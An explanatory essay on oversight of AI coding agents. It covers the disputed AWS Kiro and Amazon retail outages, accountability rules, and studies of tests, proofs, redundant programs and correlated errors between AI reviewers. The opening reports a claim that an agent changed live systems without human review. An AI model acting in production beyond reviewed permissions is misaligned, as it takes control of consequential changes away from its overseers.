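The first was in December 2025. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* relays a Financial Times report that a 13-hour interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, involved the AI agent Kiro. One of the newspaper's four unnamed sources said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. In *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* (2026), Amazon replied that the cause was user error, because someone had set up access permissions wrongly, and that this could have happened with any tool. The company added that the interruption affected only a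 service for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

The second set came in March 2026, when Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in a week. In one, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. According to a Financial Times report described by Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, an internal document written for a meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. Roytburg also cites CNBC's report that a senior vice president planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

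Amazon said in a second correction that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved the tool, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed the scale of the damage on its own systems, which had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

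Even if the press accounts are entirely accurate, these incidents can't show that engineers had lost the ability to supervise. Nobody outside the company knows how well the engineers understood their systems, or whether they would have understood them better a few years earlier. Ginac, who uses the incidents as an illustration, says the same. The engineer who followed the wiki's advice may have lacked the knowledge to question it, but may equally have been in a hurry or trusted a source that sounded authoritative. We also can't tell whether AI made outages more common, because large websites had outages long before agents existed, and a few incidents aren't enough to compare outage rates.

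The incidents do show other ways supervision can fail. If the newspaper's source is right about December, nobody reviewed the agent's action before it took effect, so how much the engineers knew made no difference. In March, by Amazon's account, an engineer and an AI tool both relied on an outdated document about the system. The pair had more information than the engineer alone, but the extra information was wrong.

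Amazon reportedly responded with peer review and a corrected wiki. Ginac points out that both limit the damage from a lack of understanding but don't test whether anyone understands the system. A second reviewer who knows no more than the first may approve the same mistake.

### Who answers for the change?

According to GeekWire, the underlying question in the December dispute was who, or what, is responsible when an agent is involved. Under existing rules for dangerous systems, people and organizations are nearly always responsible, and those people are expected to be competent.

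IEC 61508 is the main international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software, such as a system that shuts down a chemical plant. It requires an organization to identify the people responsible for each stage of the work and to make sure they are competent for their duties. Competence covers training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications. The standard requires more competence where a failure would be worse or the design is newer.

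The 2010 edition predates coding agents, and it doesn't settle whether an engineer is competent if she can do her job only with an agent's help. It also has rules for checking software tools, but Siddique argues that these concern whether a tool works correctly, not how its output affects the reader. Even if every item on an AI's list of hazards is accurate, the list could make the reviewer less likely to notice hazards it omits.

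Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with the overseer more directly. It requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
- interpret the system's output correctly
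- ignore or reverse that output
- stop the system.

Another article requires organizations that use such systems to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these requirements apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

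Article 14 wouldn't normally cover the payment engineer even then, because using an agent to write code for a shop isn't in itself a high-risk use under the Act. But it shows that lawmakers expect a supervisor to recognize a bad result, which is the ability that the paradox of supervision threatens. They don't require her to be able to do the system's work herself, so the law leaves room for some of her knowledge to decline. Asking her to stay aware of automation bias may achieve little, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent it.

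Both sets of rules place duties on people and organizations but none on a pair, and with good reason. When we hold someone to account, we expect them to explain what they did, accept the consequences and do better next time. An engineer and her agent can explain a change together, perhaps better than she could alone. But the pair has no money to pay damages and no license to lose, and it stops existing when she changes jobs or the company switches to another agent.

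Courts hold companies responsible as groups, as the Paris court did with Air France and Airbus. But a company has assets, directors and a legal identity that survives when its employees leave, and an engineer and an AI agent have none of these as a pair. Lawmakers could perhaps invent something similar for pairs, though the money would presumably have to come from the employer or the AI provider, so they would answer for the pair.

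The pair can have the knowledge while the engineer has the responsibility, but she may then have to answer for decisions she can't judge. One of Anthropic's engineers expected to be accountable someday for the work of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes". If ten agents each finish six changes a day, an engineer who spends a full eight hours reviewing them has eight minutes for each. If she misses a log line, her employer can blame her for approving the change, but the employer chose the number of agents and the time she had.

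An engineer who knows less can still do part of the supervising. She can see that a change affects payments, admit that she can't tell whether it is safe, and refuse to approve it until a colleague who knows the service has read it. This takes much less knowledge than finding a fault herself. But it only works if she recognizes which changes are beyond her, a colleague still knows the service, and her employer accepts the delay.

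## Can tests, proofs, second agents or regular practice fill the gap?

A defender of relying on the pair can answer the safety case by saying that customers need something to stop the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't have to be anyone's knowledge of the code. An automatic check can examine every change the same way, and it will keep applying the rule about card numbers after everyone at the shop has forgotten it.

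*Model-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Davis, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Davis built DocAble, a system for making documents accessible, in about 20 weeks with six to eight agents working at once. The agents made around 1,000 sets of changes a week, too many for one engineer to review, and quality fell as the system grew. Davis responded by turning recurring judgments into automatic checks. DocAble ended up with about 540,000 lines of product code and 1.6 million lines of tests, models, documentation and other support. The project had no comparison group, so it can't show that the checks worked better than other methods would have. People still had to decide what the system should do and what evidence was enough to accept a change.

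### What tests catch

An ordinary automated test runs the program on an example and compares the result with the answer somebody expected. These tests are good at catching changes that break something that used to work. They missed the log line because nobody had thought to test the log's contents.

A *property-based test* starts from a rule that should hold for every input. One of Ginac's examples is that an account balance never goes negative without an overdraft flag. A tool then generates many inputs and reports any that break the rule. At the shop, the rule could be that no log entry contains a card number. The tool would send thousands of invented payments through the service and search the log for their card numbers. The test would almost certainly have caught the log line, even if the engineer had forgotten the rule.

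As Ginac says, this is a test and not a proof, because a pass means only that none of the inputs tried broke the rule. Rare faults can easily get through. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, the program has a 98% chance of passing 200 random tests (0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98).

The problem is much worse when lives depend on the software. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't establish how reliable such software is. Suppose a flight-control program must fail less than once in a billion hours. To be 95% confident of this from testing alone, engineers would have to run it for about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand computers about 340 years.

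### What a proof leaves open

A machine-checked proof can cover every input. Someone writes a *formal specification*, a precise logical statement of what the program must do, and a proof that the program does it. A proof checker then verifies each step. If the proof passes, it is as good from an agent as from a mathematician, so an engineer who can't follow the code could still rule out a class of errors. Davis and colleagues treat proof as the strictest version of their approach, but they doubt that expressing everything in ordinary, fast-changing software in one formal logic is practical.

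A proof shows that the program meets the specification, but not that the specification is right. Suppose an agent proves that the payment service never copies the card-number field into a log. If some customers type their card number into the delivery notes, and the service logs those notes, card numbers still end up in the logs even though the proof is correct. A property-based test would probably miss this too, unless somebody had thought to put card numbers in the test customers' delivery notes.

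An agent could draft the specification and might well cover the delivery notes. But someone still has to judge whether the draft covers everything the shop wants and has promised, because testing the program against the draft can't show that. That person may not need to know how the code works or to be an engineer.

Tests and proofs therefore give engineers a good reason to give up some knowledge of the implementation. But they make it more important that somebody understands what the system is for, because a mistake in the specification can pass every check based on it.

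Tests and proofs help more with preventing failures than with repairing them. They keep working when the agent is unavailable, but an engineer may learn little from a failed test about how to fix the program.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Redundancy is another substitute for knowledge. Several programmers write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the programmers' mistakes are unrelated, two good programs will hardly ever fail on the same input.

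Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether programmers who work separately make unrelated mistakes. Working alone, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

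Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some students had made the same mistake. For example, more than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180°, as well as when it is 0°. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed all affected programs from both universities, so none of them came from a single group of students taught by the same people.

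Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Alternatively, compilers and tests may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. In that case, the mistakes that survive good testing are the ones a second programmer is most likely to make too.

These were common-cause failures, like the one on Flight 447, but the cause was a misunderstanding of geometry rather than ice crystals. Having three versions of a program may give a system little protection against errors in a step that all three programmers found confusing.

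The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of redundancy attacked it, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded that redundant programs may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that redundancy is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Using different agents often didn't help. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

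The most common mistake again involved geometry. The program has to find the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be enormous if the points are almost in a line.

Voting still improved reliability. A majority vote among three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. The worst group of three failed on 419 inputs, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the programs share.

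### A second agent as reviewer

Few companies will build every program three times, but many can afford a second agent to review the first one's work. The second agent can read every line and catch slips, forgotten cases and violations of rules it knows. It would probably have objected to card numbers in a log. How much protection it adds depends on how often it misses what the first agent missed.

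Language models seem to share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched only a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Better models may therefore be less useful for catching each other's mistakes.

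Larger groups have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged how pairs of sentences were related, and together they gave about as much information as two independent judges. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) studied 67 models and found problems that every model tested got wrong. These made up 5.2% of one set of mathematics problems and 7.9% of a set of coding tasks. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved them.

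Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers miss the same error. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of errors that each one misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two agents review 1,000 faulty changes and each misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, or 10 changes. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both will miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7%, or 37 changes. The second agent is still very useful, because it catches 63 of the 100 faulty changes that the first misses. But someone who assumed the misses were unrelated would expect only about a quarter of the actual failures.

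A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for at least some tasks. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of about 0.25 to 0.42 when models judged whether fixed statements were true. They didn't test code review, and they note that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model checks another's work. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but made little difference to how many false statements both accepted, which depended more on each model's accuracy.

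The same formula gives a reason to keep a person involved. If the engineer's misses are unrelated to the first agent's, she can miss 37% of faults, making her a much worse reviewer overall than the second agent, and still add as much protection (0.1 × 0.37 = 3.7% of faults missed by both her and the first agent). But if she forgets so much that she misses 70%, 7% of faults will get past them both, and the second agent becomes the better choice.

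The engineer's mistakes may be related to the agent's, though. Students and agents both had trouble with the geometry in the missile program. She is also more likely to repeat the agent's mistake if she reads its explanation before looking at the code, which is one reason to let her review the code first.

A reviewer who can't judge an answer can still look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues paired each statement with its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a reviewer can notice this without knowing the right answer. But two agents that consistently give the same false answer will pass this check.

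A second agent does not solve the specification problem either. If it has been told only that the engineer wants failures to be easier to diagnose, it may approve a change that achieves this but breaks a promise to a customer. If both agents come from the same provider, one outage can make both unavailable.

### Keeping pilots in practice

An organization can try to maintain a person's knowledge instead of replacing it, as aviation has tried to do for years. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, that encouraged airlines to promote flying by hand when appropriate. The alert was advice, and it allowed that other measures might work as well.

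The FAA issued a second alert in 2017. According to Werfelman (2017), the agency said that maintaining and improving the knowledge and skills for manual flight was necessary for safety, and that crews should choose suitable conditions for practice. It also wanted airlines to teach this on the ground and reinforce it in flight training and proficiency checks, the tests airline pilots must pass regularly.

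The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123, 2022) offers guidance and recommended practices for managing automation, monitoring the flight and flying by hand. A passage from it, as quoted by bLizZuE on a pilots' forum, encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically.

Simulator practice takes pilots away from their normal work, and practice on an ordinary flight may add risk. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, recommended that airlines formally assess that risk before setting their policies. According to a regional paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, many pilots are reluctant or unable to practice.

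The ICAO paper also cites a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, in which less-practiced first officers on the Airbus A340 generally had more difficulty than those on the smaller A320. We'd expect this if practice preserves skill, but the difference in aircraft may also have contributed. The study didn't test the FAA's guidance, so it doesn't show how much difference the guidance makes.

Practice also has to cover the right skills. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study needed practice at keeping track of the flight more than at handling the controls. The FAA counts cognitive and communication skills as part of manual flying. For an engineer, typing out a few functions without an agent would exercise the wrong skills. Tracing a fault through the payment service by herself would be closer to what she might need to do in an emergency.

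Vaishya and Vaish propose something similar for surgeons in training, with periodic "AI-off" assessments. The trainee makes a diagnosis and a plan, then sees the AI's recommendation and explains what it added and where it might be wrong. Some cases would include AI advice that experts disagree with, so a trainee couldn't pass just by agreeing. The assessments would take teaching time, and Vaishya and Vaish report no trial of them.

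### Working it out before using the agent

Ginac proposes that engineers work out the most consequential changes themselves instead of just reviewing the agent's version. An organization would decide in advance which changes qualify, such as any that touch a shared service or customers' data. Even an experienced engineer who is new to a system would first work out and defend a change to part of it without generating any code, and only then use an agent on that part.

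This might have prevented the problem with the log line. If the engineer had written the line herself, she would have had to choose what to record, and she might have thought about card numbers then. She could also have compared her version with the agent's, and any difference could have revealed a mistake. But the organization has to choose which changes to treat this way by what they touch. If the agent or a hurried engineer could label the log line a minor change, nobody would work it out separately.

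Suppose a team makes 200 changes a month and 5% of them qualify. At four hours each, working out those 10 changes would take 40 hours a month, about a quarter of one engineer's time. Ginac acknowledges that the proposal would slow delivery and that none of these measures has been validated. The puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues offers only weak support for working first.

Ginac also suggests a less demanding exercise. Before releasing an important change, the engineer predicts how it would behave in a particular failure, such as the payment provider sending the same confirmation twice. This may catch a problem and also tests whether she understands the change.

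### Learning from the agent's reasoning

A prototype called SHIELD tries to teach engineers without taking work away from the agent. Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Teach*, designed it to work like this:

1. The coding agent records each change, its reasons, the alternatives it considered and its confidence.
2. SHIELD looks for an idea that the engineer may not know, using a record of what she has learned and the code she has written herself.
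3. It puts a question in a queue for her to answer when she likes.
4. If the answer shows a gap, SHIELD gives her a short lesson, tests her again and updates its record.

In an example of how SHIELD works, an agent changes how a payment service retries failed messages. The new code waits longer after each failure and varies the delay randomly, which prevents many retries from arriving at once. SHIELD asks the engineer to explain the main idea, finds that she only partly understands it and prepares a lesson.

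This takes less of her time than writing the code would, but she can leave the questions unanswered. Mehra and colleagues have shown SHIELD to people at their company, Accenture, and describe the feedback as promising. They haven't yet tested whether it improves learning or affects productivity.

SHIELD may work better for general ideas than for the details of one system. It favors lessons that an engineer could use elsewhere, but the reason for an odd-looking check in the payment service may be useful only there. SHIELD also depends on the agent's reasoning. If the agent never considered card numbers when it wrote the log line, its records wouldn't mention them, and SHIELD's lesson might omit them too and cover logging formats instead.

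### A product list and an aircraft

For a web feature that is easy to reverse, such as a new sort order for the shop's product list, the substitutes are probably enough. Automated tests can check that nothing disappears from the list, a second agent can read the code, and the shop can try the change on a few customers first. It would rarely be worth an engineer's time to work out the change separately. But someone still has to know that the shop promised not to use medical purchases to rank products, because reversing the change wouldn't undo what the list had already revealed about customers.

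An aircraft or a medical device needs both answers. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems that ran separately written programs and compared the results. On Swedish railways, a disagreement turned the signals red. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and a large enough disagreement disconnected the system, so the crew had to continue with backup procedures. A train can wait at a red signal, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so the A310 also needed pilots who knew those procedures. In both systems, the comparison would have missed a mistake that the two programs shared.

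Medical devices differ in the same way. A radiotherapy machine can usually switch off its beam when two calculations disagree, but a ventilator can't simply stop. The hospital needs a backup method of keeping the patient breathing, and staff who have practiced using it.

The engineers who build these systems are rarely there when one fails. Their knowledge matters more beforehand, when they decide what the system must do and look for a single cause that could defeat several safeguards, and afterward, when they must find out whether other aircraft or ventilators of the same model have the same fault. Nobody has shown that Ginac's exercises would preserve that knowledge. But testing can't establish that such a system is reliable enough, and its safeguards may share a mistake, so spending 40 hours a month on the exercises seems reasonable.
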